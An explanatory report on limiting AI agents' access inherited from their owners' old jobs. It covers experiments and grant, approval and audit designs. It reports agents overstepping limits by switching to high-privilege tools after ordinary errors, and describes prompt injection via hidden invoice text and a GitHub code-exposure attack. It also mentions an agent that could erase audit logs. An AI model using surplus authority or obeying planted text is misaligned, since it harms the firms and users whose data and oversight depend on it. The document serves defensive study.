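But labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, saw an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. The original scoring counts the labels-only run as a success because the agent tried every ordinary tool first, even though a retry would have made the powerful tool unnecessary.

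The original measure can therefore miss a lot of unneeded privilege. Without help, Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested the two smaller Qwen models on error-free versions of the scenarios. Only 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs and 6.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's involved a high-privilege tool. These rates are probably better estimates of how often such models use surplus authority when nothing goes wrong. An agent that handles dozens of tasks a day could still do so daily.

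The drawback of Claude's low rate is that it finished only 19.9% of tasks without help. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A firm worried about Ruth's leftover access might be happy with that, but Ruth would have to finish many of the tasks herself.

The results also vary between the two studies. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the first and 12.9% in the second, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may behave differently. The ranking of models is therefore less useful than the finding that errors lead many of them to use more authority.

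Labels of this kind also can't identify leftover access, because they show how powerful a tool is but not whether its owner still needs it. Ruth's right to create suppliers would get the same label as any other ordinary write permission.

### Files that employees could always open

An office assistant may use dormant access just by running a search, without choosing a powerful tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers questions by searching an organisation's documents. The UK government's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* explains that Copilot takes on the user's permissions and retrieves only what that person could normally open. The report warns that this may reveal files that people shouldn't have had access to.

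If Ruth asks Copilot about staff costs, it could draw on the payroll files from the acquisition, even if she has forgotten that she has access to them. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blames permissions in its title but also warns that Copilot turns hidden access into "instant discovery".

Information Age reported that more than 7,600 Australian government staff could use Copilot in a trial in the first half of 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* found that Copilot let some of them open documents they should not have had permission to see, largely because agencies hadn't secured their data first. One agency's representative called this "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue". In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), an employee commented, "I never thought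 I had access to [this data]".

These accounts establish that it happens, but not how often. Vendors have published numbers, and none of them measures quite the right thing.

| Source | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric AI | Copilot accessed almost 3 million sensitive records per customer in six months | Whether users had opened them before, or needed them |
| ShareGate survey | 29% of over 850 IT and security leaders said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they shouldn't have accessed | How many files and people |
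| CoreView survey | 73% of enterprises worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally | Whether it is |

The first figure, from Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025), probably includes records that Copilot searched but never showed to anyone. The same customers averaged only a little over 3,000 interactions with Copilot, which works out to nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction if both averages cover the same use. Nobody reads that many records in an answer. The company also left out values below 1,000, which would raise the average.

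Salivio (2026), in *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence*, reports a ShareGate survey in which 93% of leaders said they were confident in their controls. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) is a survey of opinion. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) argues that most organisations have never measured what their users can access. ShareGate, CoreView and Cyera all sell products for managing this kind of problem.

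Much of this exposure also has little to do with job history. Employees often share files through links that anyone in the organisation can open, and Concentric AI found that 57% of the records its customers shared this way contained sensitive information. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security* cites an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all employees. Most employees may never have opened these folders, but their access isn't left over from an earlier job.

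A company could use its own logs to measure how often an assistant shows employees files they have access to but don't use. For each file the assistant shows an employee, the company would check whether the employee had been able to open it for at least a year without doing so. Oso found that workers leave 96% of their permissions unused, which suggests that there are many such files but doesn't show how many an assistant would bring up.

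### Does anyone trace an agent's access to its owner's old jobs?

No published study appears to have traced an agent's authority back through its owner's job history. Research on delegation tends to start when the owner hands authority to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, compares methods by how they establish who acts for whom, limit the authority they pass to an agent and enforce those limits as it works. A method can do all three correctly and still pass on Ruth's purchasing rights if they fall within the limits she set.

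The claim that leftover access is more dangerous when an agent holds it combines findings from separate studies. Audits show that people keep access after changing jobs, experiments show that agents sometimes use more authority than a task needs, and the Australian trial shows that an assistant can bring up files its user should never have been able to open. Each step is plausible, but the size of the combined effect is unknown. It could be small if agents mostly use surplus authority when it helps with the task, because much leftover access is no help with the tasks agents are given.

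To test this directly, researchers could create two copies of an account like Ruth's in a simulated company, one with her 37 leftover entitlements and one without, and give agents the same few hundred tasks in each. Some tasks would run smoothly, some would include temporary errors, and others would include a planted instruction. The difference in harmful actions between the two accounts would be the effect of the leftover access. Human volunteers would also do the same ordinary tasks, after working in the simulated company long enough to forget what access they had. Comparing their results with the agents' would show how much of the effect comes from the agent.

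## How should an agent's access be granted?

Ruth's firm can keep an agent away from her leftover access by cleaning up her account, but ordinary access reviews seem to remove only a small part of the excess. The firm can also grant the agent's access in a way that doesn't pass the leftovers on. The five main ways to grant access differ in how they handle her leftover access and the job-to-task gap.

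### Five designs compared

Suppose the firm runs one finance agent for everyone in purchasing, accounts and planning, and Ruth asks it for the monthly report, which needs 6 entitlements. A role designed for the agent would need 90 entitlements to serve all three departments. Ruth's planning job needs 60 of these, including the 6 for the report. She holds another 10 only because she used to work in purchasing and accounts, and she doesn't hold the remaining 20.

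1. The firm copies the owner's access, so the agent gets all 200 of Ruth's entitlements.
2. The firm gives the agent a role of its own. The agent then has all 90 entitlements in that role, whoever it is working for.
3. The system allows only what both the owner's account and the agent's role permit. For Ruth, that is 70 entitlements.
4. Software reads each request and computes the access it needs. If the software makes no mistakes, the agent gets 6 entitlements.
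5. The agent starts small and borrows more on request. It might always hold the 2 entitlements that all its tasks need, and borrow the other 4 for a few minutes.

| Design | Most held during the report | Excess outside Ruth's job | Job-to-task gap | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the owner | 200 | 46 | 148 | 194 |
| Agent's own role | 90 | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Only what both permit | 70 | 10 | 54 | 64 |
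| Computed for each task | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start small and lend | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying Ruth's access is simple, and it gives the agent all her entitlements. If the agent works through her live account, the agent also loses any rights later removed from it. If an administrator instead copied her entitlements into a new account, the agent keeps her old purchasing rights even after she loses them.

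A separate role makes the agent's access independent of Ruth's job history, so cleaning up her account doesn't change what the agent can do. But the role includes 30 entitlements outside her job, 20 of which she doesn't hold. Unless something else stops her, she could get the agent to do things she isn't allowed to do herself, which is the confused-deputy problem.

The third design prevents this. Surapani and colleagues treat the user, the organisation that runs the agent and the agent itself as layers, and argue that authority should only shrink as it passes from one to the next. However, Ruth's 10 leftover entitlements pass both tests. The agent's role includes them because it works for buyers and accountants, and her account includes them because nobody removed them. Leftover access therefore gets through where a shared agent serves one of the owner's old departments. An agent that served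 only planners wouldn't have this problem. The firm could also avoid it by comparing the agent's role with the role for Ruth's current job instead of with her whole account.

The first three designs leave a large job-to-task gap because they grant access without regard to what Ruth asked for. The zeros in the last two rows depend on software or people judging each task correctly, which the available tests show is hard.

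### Computing access for each task

Noyan tested a version of the fourth design on the 600 labelled requests from a fictional company. The company has six departments, each with a role limit, which is a fixed list of permissions based on the company's written policy. A classifier predicts from each request which of the 15 permissions the task needs. The agent gets a permission only if the department's role limit includes it and the classifier predicts that the task needs it.

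The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. Noyan's risk scale gives four permissions a weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of 31.

| What limits the agent | Average weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
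| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding role limits to the classifier gained only 0.2 percentage points, and that gain came from two requests where the limit withheld a permission the task needed.

The share removed includes needed permissions that the system wrongly withheld, so it doesn't measure how much of the excess was removed. It also could never reach 100%, since every useful task needs some access. The classifier left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which only 0.53 was unneeded. On these figures, the role limits alone removed about a third of the unneeded weight, while the classifier removed about 98%, nearly closing the job-to-task gap for these requests.

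However, the trained classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5, after seeing six examples, did so in 11%, but it gave at least one unneeded permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the classifier. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

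The task would probably be harder in a real firm, which may have thousands of entitlements instead of 15. Noyan also trained and tested the classifier on the same six departments, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new department.

### Role limits without a history

Noyan's role limits come from an invented company's policy, so they don't include access that employees kept from earlier jobs, such as the right to create suppliers kept by someone who moved from purchasing to accounts. A real firm that based its role limits on the access its staff already hold could get worse results, because this method, called role mining, can build leftover access into the roles.

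Noyan's role limits removed 27.9% of the total weight, leaving an average of 22.35. If job histories had added just 3, the weight of one high-risk permission, to every department's limit, the limits would have removed only 18.2%.

With the classifier running, this would hardly affect ordinary tasks, since the classifier removes 84.2% on its own. It would matter when the classifier fails, because the role limit would then be the only limit left. Noyan tested only legitimate requests, and warns that an attacker who can alter a task's description can make the classifier grant too much.

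Suppose hidden text in an invoice adds creating a supplier to Ruth's request. The classifier would correctly label the task as needing the right to create suppliers. A limit based on her planning job would block that right, but one based on everything in her account would allow it. Computing access for each task therefore closes the job-to-task gap on honest requests, but it still needs a limit that excludes the owner's leftover access.

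Noyan also tried three rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and calling outside websites. With the classifier running, the rules never removed anything. With only the role limits, they reduced the weight of three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission in the forbidden pair, but the department's role contained both. Noyan suggests applying such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, but didn't test this.

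Another option is to let a person correct the permissions that software proposes. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that works out permissions from a request and shows them to the user, who can change them before they take effect. But permissions can overlap, so removing one may not end the access. Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. If access granted for one task has no end date, the agent keeps it after the task is done.

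### Lending access for a few minutes

If a task turns out to need more access than the agent has, the system can lend it some. Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed version of this fifth design, called *elastic least privilege*. It has five parts:

- The *baseline* is the small amount of access that the agent always holds.
- The *envelope* is the most it can have unless its owner changes the policy.
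- The *ceiling* forbids dangerous operations and combinations, and no budget can buy them.
- A *lease* is a loan of access that ends automatically, or earlier if the agent returns it.
- The *budget* pays for the leases and refills over time.

The price of borrowed access depends on how powerful it is, how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, and how often it has asked:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

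Each w is the power of one borrowed right, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s is the same for everything the agent has borrowed. In the paper's example, the forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends information out or changes something. If the agent has one of the three, s is 1.5. If it has two, s rises to 3 and the system refuses the third. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for requests that closely follow others.

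Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline access already lets it read public issues, which strangers can write. This gives it untrusted input, so s is 1.5. Borrowing read access to the code therefore uses 1.5 units a minute.

After six minutes, the agent has found the fault and asks to write to the repository. Anyone can see changes to a public repository, so writing counts as an outside channel, and s rises to 3. Because the agent made another request six minutes earlier, h for the write is about 1.22. The cost is now:

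3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute

The agent fixes the build and returns both rights six minutes later, having used about 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. The example's budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so a full budget would fall to about 546 by the end of the task.

The system shows these prices to the model before it chooses a tool. In Ruth's case, this might discourage the agent from using her old administrator rights when the ledger is briefly unavailable. If the ledger counts as sensitive data and nothing else raises the price, reading it costs 1.5 units a minute, while administering the old database costs 13.5.

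But the same rates would do little to protect the payroll files. Opening them is also a read, and the session already contains sensitive data from the ledger, so it would also use 1.5 units a minute. The envelope has to protect the files. If the firm sets it to everything Ruth holds, the agent can borrow all her leftover access. The lease limits how long, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds.

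The second example, based on the GitHub attack that exposed private code, shows a similar limit. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing the code, even after the leases end, because the session still counts as having seen sensitive data.

The baseline can also grow. If an agent keeps borrowing the same access, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. Parkinson and colleagues treat repeated borrowing as a reason to review the access, since it doesn't prove that permanent access is safe. The owner would still have to notice when the agent was borrowing access it didn't need.

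Nobody has tested the scheme with a working agent. Its numbers are illustrative, and the paper leaves open whether agents would respond to the prices. The closest evidence is the experiment in which labels showing each tool's privilege cost made most models slower to choose powerful tools. Those labels weren't tied to a budget, so the experiment can't show what enforcing one would add.

### Asking the user

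The elastic scheme prompts the owner for approval when the budget can't cover a request. Many current products prompt much more often. The 93% approval rate for permission prompts comes from Anthropic's post about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

Access reviewers approve at a similar rate. In the telecommunications company's campaign, they kept 98.7% of the access they decided on. Neither rate alone proves that people were careless, because each also depends on how many requests deserved approval.

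Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfectly careful user rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous ones.

Telling these users apart requires some prompts with known answers. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a study environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

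This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't risking their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

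A prompt has some advantages over an access review. The user has just given the agent a task, so they know what the access is for, while a manager reviewing Ruth's account may not know why she has a particular right. A mistaken approval may also allow only one action, whereas a mistake in a review can leave the access in place for another year. But the user wants the task finished, and rejecting the prompt may delay it.

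The first advantage disappears when users tell the agent to stop asking for permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The user creates such a rule to get through one task, but it then applies to later ones, much like an exception that nobody revokes.

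### Rules and automatic reviewers

People might make better decisions if they set rules before they are busy with a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

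The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer. Most people put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and "allow" rules let the other 15 through.

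The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but fewer prompts alone didn't make people more careful. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, but the experiment compared three whole designs, so it can't isolate the reason.

In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad prompt in a session that could include more than 50. The students who reviewed access also did well when half the entitlements were excessive. A firm should therefore be wary of relying on approvals when almost every request is harmless, as is normal for a well-behaved agent.

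An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge what the user agreed to. In tests Anthropic described in March, its reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

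Claude Code let tools that only read files run without checking with the reviewer, because they can't change anything. This matters particularly for leftover access, because a similar system in Ruth's firm might stop an agent from sending her payroll files outside the company, but it wouldn't stop the agent from opening them and putting the salaries in a report.

### Predicting what the user would say

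Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only.

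The researchers used the "always" and "never" answers to build a model that combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the predictions in which the model was most confident, but these covered only 25.9% of requests.

The data contained 5,244 grants and 2,319 denials, so approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without a person's earlier decisions, the model was right only 66.9% of the time, so it needs some history to do better than that, although even a few earlier decisions helped a lot. With the full history, it still approved 15.2% of the requests that people had denied.

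A deeper problem for excess authority is that this model predicts what a person would allow, whereas Noyan's classifier tries to predict what a task needs. The two can differ widely. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78% of the time. A model that learned from such answers could predict people's choices very accurately and still grant a lot of unneeded access.

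A model trained on a person's past permission decisions could also carry them into a new job. If Ruth always let her agent look up supplier records when she worked in purchasing, the model would probably keep allowing it after she moved to planning. The firm would need to discard or recheck the history whenever she changed jobs, just as it should recheck her entitlements. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues studied people's willingness to share personal data, and none of the participants changed jobs during the study.

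### What current guidance recommends

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. This matches the second design, in which the agent's access doesn't depend on the owner's job history.

But an agent with its own identity can build up a history too. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad role for reading data, then add write access so it can fix the problems it finds. They often grant more than they intended and rarely revisit the decision. For the agent, this is much like a job change. If a team later goes back to doing the repairs itself, the agent will still have the write access from its earlier work.

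Microsoft also advises firms to build agents' roles around small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket, instead of around departments. Noyan's results broadly support this, since department-wide role limits removed only about a third of the unneeded weight. But Noyan didn't test task-sized roles, only department roles and access computed for each request. Task-sized roles would probably remove an amount between the two. Narrower roles also give a firm more roles to maintain.

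Microsoft recommends giving agents minimal access by default and temporarily increasing it for work that needs more, until that work ends. This is close to the elastic scheme without its prices and budget. Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if it has no expiry mechanism, as tends to happen with exceptions granted to people.

Two other recommendations have weaker evidence behind them. Microsoft suggests extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data. Approval may work better for a few unusual actions than with constant prompts, but none of the experiments above tested approval limited to such actions. Microsoft also recommends regular access reviews, but reviewers revoked 1.2% of access in the campaign above, which gives little reason to rely on reviews to remove excess access.

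International guidance drawn up in 2026 by researchers, AI companies and government bodies goes further on the job-to-task gap. It recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase. The two sets of advice are compatible because a firm can keep one identity for an agent, to record who did what, and still change its entitlements with every task. Governments and developers broadly agree on the principle of least privilege for agents, but this doesn't show how well any of these methods achieves it.

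For Ruth's agent, the evidence favours a combination of designs. The agent would have its own identity and a small baseline of access. Software would compute the extra access for each request, up to a limit based on Ruth's current job, and that access would end with the task. The agent would need Ruth's approval only for rare actions that she couldn't undo. Her leftover access would stay out of the agent's reach even if nobody cleaned up her account.

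The hardest part would be setting the limit, because the firm has no reliable list of what planners need. It could start with the tasks planners give the agent and rerun them without particular entitlements to see which are needed. That would take far less work than describing Ruth's whole job, but the firm would have to make a decision about each new kind of task before the agent could do it.

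## How should an agent's access be audited?

Even if Ruth's firm grants its next agent only the access each task needs, the agents it connected earlier keep the access they have. The firm can reduce it only if it knows which agents exist, what each one can do and how much of that access somebody still needs. The procedure below is based on research on people's access and on standard sampling statistics, so applying it to agents is an inference.

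### Making the list

The firm should record each agent's owner, purpose and source of authority. The source may be the owner's token, the owner's browser session, a service account or the agent's own identity, and it determines whose entitlements the auditor looks up.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines what can happen without such a list. A team in a hurry connects a purchasing agent through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find changes to suppliers' bank details and orders that broke the purchasing policy. The agent has no named sponsor, so nobody is clearly responsible for explaining why it had that access.

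Software vendors are building registries of agents, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, warns that agents on employees' own machines make a central list hard to keep. A firm can estimate how many agents its registry is missing by making a second list from other sources, such as token records and software invoices. Suppose the registry has 120 agents, the second list has 80, and 60 appear on both. The second list then includes half of the registered agents. If it also includes half of all agents, the firm has about 160, and 20 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an agent that an employee runs on a laptop without telling anyone tends to be missing from both.

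The firm then needs to record when and why each agent, or the owner whose access it uses, received each entitlement. A free-text box for the reason won't achieve much, since hospital staff and access reviewers have filled such boxes with meaningless characters. It would be better to link each grant to an existing record, such as a job, a project or a type of task, and to state what will end the grant. If the reason for an old grant is lost, the auditor should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

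### Judging a random sample

A firm with 500 agents and 40 entitlements each has 20,000 entitlements to judge. It doesn't need to judge them all to find out how much is excess. For a simple random sample, the number required is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected share of excess, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the firm expects about 20% of the entitlements to be unnecessary for the owner's job and wants to be within 4 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.0016, or about 385. If it has no idea what to expect, it should use p = 0.5, which gives 601. A sample of 385 gives almost the same precision whether the firm has 20,000 entitlements or 2 million.

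The formula assumes that entitlements are independent, but in practice excess entitlements cluster by owner. If one of Ruth's purchasing rights is left over, the others probably are too, so sampling ten entitlements from her account provides less information than sampling one from each of ten people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size it gives by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of entitlements sampled per owner and ρ is how strongly entitlements of the same owner resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The table uses ρ = 0.1 only as an illustration, and a firm would have to estimate its own value from a small pilot.

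| Entitlements sampled per owner | Multiplier | Sample needed | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 538 | 108 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,115 | 56 |

Sampling more owners, with fewer entitlements from each, therefore requires fewer judgements, although the auditor has to learn about more jobs. The calculation should group entitlements by owner, not by agent, because three agents that work through Ruth's account share her history.

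Two people should independently judge whether the owner's current job requires each sampled entitlement and whether the agent's tasks require it. One should be someone who knows the work, such as an experienced planner, and the other should be someone who knows the system. They should see when and why each entitlement was granted, but not whether the last reviewer approved it, because that could influence them.

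The judges' disagreements may matter more than the sampling error. Suppose each judge calls 20% of the entitlements excess and they agree on 90% of all cases. Two people who each picked 20% at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The judges agree that 15% of the entitlements are excess and disagree about another 10%, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, depending on who is right. That range is 10 points wide, compared with 8 points for a sampling margin of 4 points on either side, and the sampling error comes on top of it. A third person can settle the disputes, but the firm should still publish how many there were.

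The report might look like this for 385 entitlements, ignoring the bundling:

| Finding | Number | Share of agents' entitlements | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from owners' earlier jobs | 42 | 10.9% | ±3.1 |
| Left over from lapsed exceptions | 20 | 5.2% | ±2.2 |
| From over-broad roles | 15 | 3.9% | ±1.9 |
| **Not needed for the owner's job** | **77** | **20.0%** | **±4.0** |
| Needed for the job but not the task | 289 | 75.1% | ±4.3 |
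| **Not needed for the task** | **366** | **95.1%** | **±2.2** |

An auditor can measure both the inherited excess and the job-to-task gap from one sample. In this invented firm, cleaning up after job changes and exceptions would remove about 16% of agents' entitlements, while the job-to-task gap accounts for 75% of them.

A sample of 385 can't show small improvements from year to year. If a second sample of the same size put inherited excess at 16%, down from 20%, the margin on the difference would be about 5.4 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Large accounts also dominate the result. If ten agents have 6 entitlements each and an eleventh has 200, the eleventh supplies 77% of an average sample, so the firm may want to sample delegated agents separately from agents with their own identity. A random sample will also mostly miss rare but dangerous rights. If 1 entitlement in 200 allows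 irreversible payments, a sample of 385 contains about two of them. The firm should have few enough of these rights to check every one.

### Auditing the reviewers

The sample measures the excess, but not how well the firm's reviewers find it. Groll and colleagues' error-detection method misses mistakes that most reviewers make. A more direct test is to plant wrong entries in the review lists and count how many the reviewers reject.

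The planted entries should exist only on the list, so that approving one gives nobody any access. They should also resemble real excess. A right to create suppliers on Ruth's list would test whether her manager remembered that she had left purchasing, whereas an obviously absurd right would test only whether the manager was paying attention. The firm needs some entries from each origin of excess, including rights that the owner's job needs but the agent's task doesn't, because reviewers may catch one type and miss another. It should also track entitlements known to be necessary, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

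The firm can use the results to estimate how much excess remains. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 100 planted entries and revoke 300 real entitlements that were excess. If they are equally good at spotting both, the 300 are about 30% of the real excess, so the lists contained about 1,000 excess entitlements and 700 remain. With 100 planted entries, the 30% catch rate has a margin of error of 9 points, which puts the starting total between about 770 and 1,430. If the planted entries were easier to spot than the real ones, that range is too low. The firm can also compare this estimate with the one from the random sample. A large difference would suggest that one of them is wrong.

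A hundred planted entries are too few to judge individual reviewers. In a campaign as large as the telecommunications company's, with 855 reviewers, most would see none. Even if a reviewer saw ten and caught three, the estimate of their catch rate would have a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points. The test works better as a measure of the whole process, and managers have less reason to resent it if the firm tells them beforehand that this is its purpose.

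Firms often report whether they finished a review, but a finished review can leave most of the excess authority in place. The telecommunications company's reviewers decided on 95% of their items but may have removed as little as 5% of the excess. A more useful report would give the excess at the start, the amount removed, the amount added since the last audit and the amount left. "Removed" should mean that the agent can no longer perform the operation. A duplicate grant may still allow it, so the firm can check by trying the operation.

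### Telling the agent's actions from its owner's

Auditors also need to know which access agents have used, and ordinary logs may not show that. If an agent works through Ruth's session, the finance system records that Ruth opened a payroll file. NIST warns that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. If Ruth said that the agent opened the file, the log couldn't show whether she was telling the truth.

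Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the details of the call, the delegated access, the time and session, and evidence of where the instruction came from. The table has a similar list for Ruth's agent.

| Field | Log of Ruth's session | Log that separates agent and owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Ruth | Reporting agent, with its session number |
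| For whom | Blank | Ruth |
| Task | Blank | Monthly report for November |
| Operation and target | Read payroll file | Read payroll file |
| Entitlement and origin | Blank | Payroll access, granted for the acquisition |
| What prompted the action | Blank | Text in a supplier's invoice |
| Approval | Blank | None |

With the second log, the firm could count how often agents used access left over from their owners' earlier work. It could also see that the instruction came from an invoice and not from Ruth. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition asked NIST for a similar distinction. Kotz reports that they want records of agents' purchases to clearly distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

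The program that runs the agent should write these records, because it can identify the credential and tool used. An agent's explanation of why it opened a file may help an investigator, but it doesn't prove what Ruth asked for. The agent must have no right to change the log. An auditor should check this specifically, because an agent with leftover administrator rights over a logging system could erase evidence of everything else it did.

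Audits will still have gaps. An agent can use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, to ask its user for more information. NIST points out that the agent could ask for a password this way and then impersonate the user. The firm's log would show an ordinary login. More detailed logs also reduce employees' privacy, because a complete record of what Ruth's agent does is a fairly complete record of Ruth's working day. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A firm could partly address that concern by letting auditors, but not Ruth's manager, see the records.

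Standards bodies worked on these problems in 2026 but did not settle them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, how to trace agents' actions back to a person's authorisation, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but the project to demonstrate solutions was still being planned in November.

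Other pieces are further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and the Coalition for Secure AI has published industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The internet's main standards body held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability at its San Francisco meeting, which Flanagan attended. Booth and colleagues also suggest using the existing provisioning protocol to create, update and revoke agents' identities across systems. That would help a firm shut an agent down everywhere at once, but the firm would still have to recognise when a shutdown was needed.

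### Checking when something changes

The evidence on people suggests that the best time to check access is when the reason for it ends. A periodic review comes too late and catches too little. If a quarterly review catches a quarter of the excess each time, an entitlement survives for an average of ten and a half months after its reason ends. If it catches a twentieth, the average is almost five years. (The average is the interval between reviews multiplied by 1/c − 1/2, where c is the share caught.)

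The end of a leaver's pay was a good trigger for removing access at the Norwegian hospital trusts, but they had no similar trigger for people who moved to another role. A trigger that depends on managers' reports is less reliable, as the US Department of Homeland Security found with leavers' identity cards. So software should suspend access automatically when someone leaves or moves, instead of reminding a manager to do it.

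| Event | Possible trigger | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes job | Personnel record | Decides whether the agent moves with the owner or stays with the team, and ends access tied to the old job after a fixed handover |
| The owner leaves | Last pay date | Suspends the agent until someone accepts responsibility for it |
| A project ends | End date set with the grant | Lets the access expire unless someone renews it |
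| The agent's purpose changes | New tools, instructions or users | Checks all its access against the new purpose |

Departures matter particularly for agents with their own identity or service account, because closing the owner's account doesn't stop them. Suppose Ruth sets up an agent that emails budget figures to department heads every Monday, then leaves the firm. The emails keep arriving, so nobody asks who is responsible for the agent. Even an agent that acted through Ruth's access may keep working if it uses an *API key*, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a service. NIST notes that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs, and that other agents could find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. The firm should cancel the keys and scheduled jobs as well as the account.

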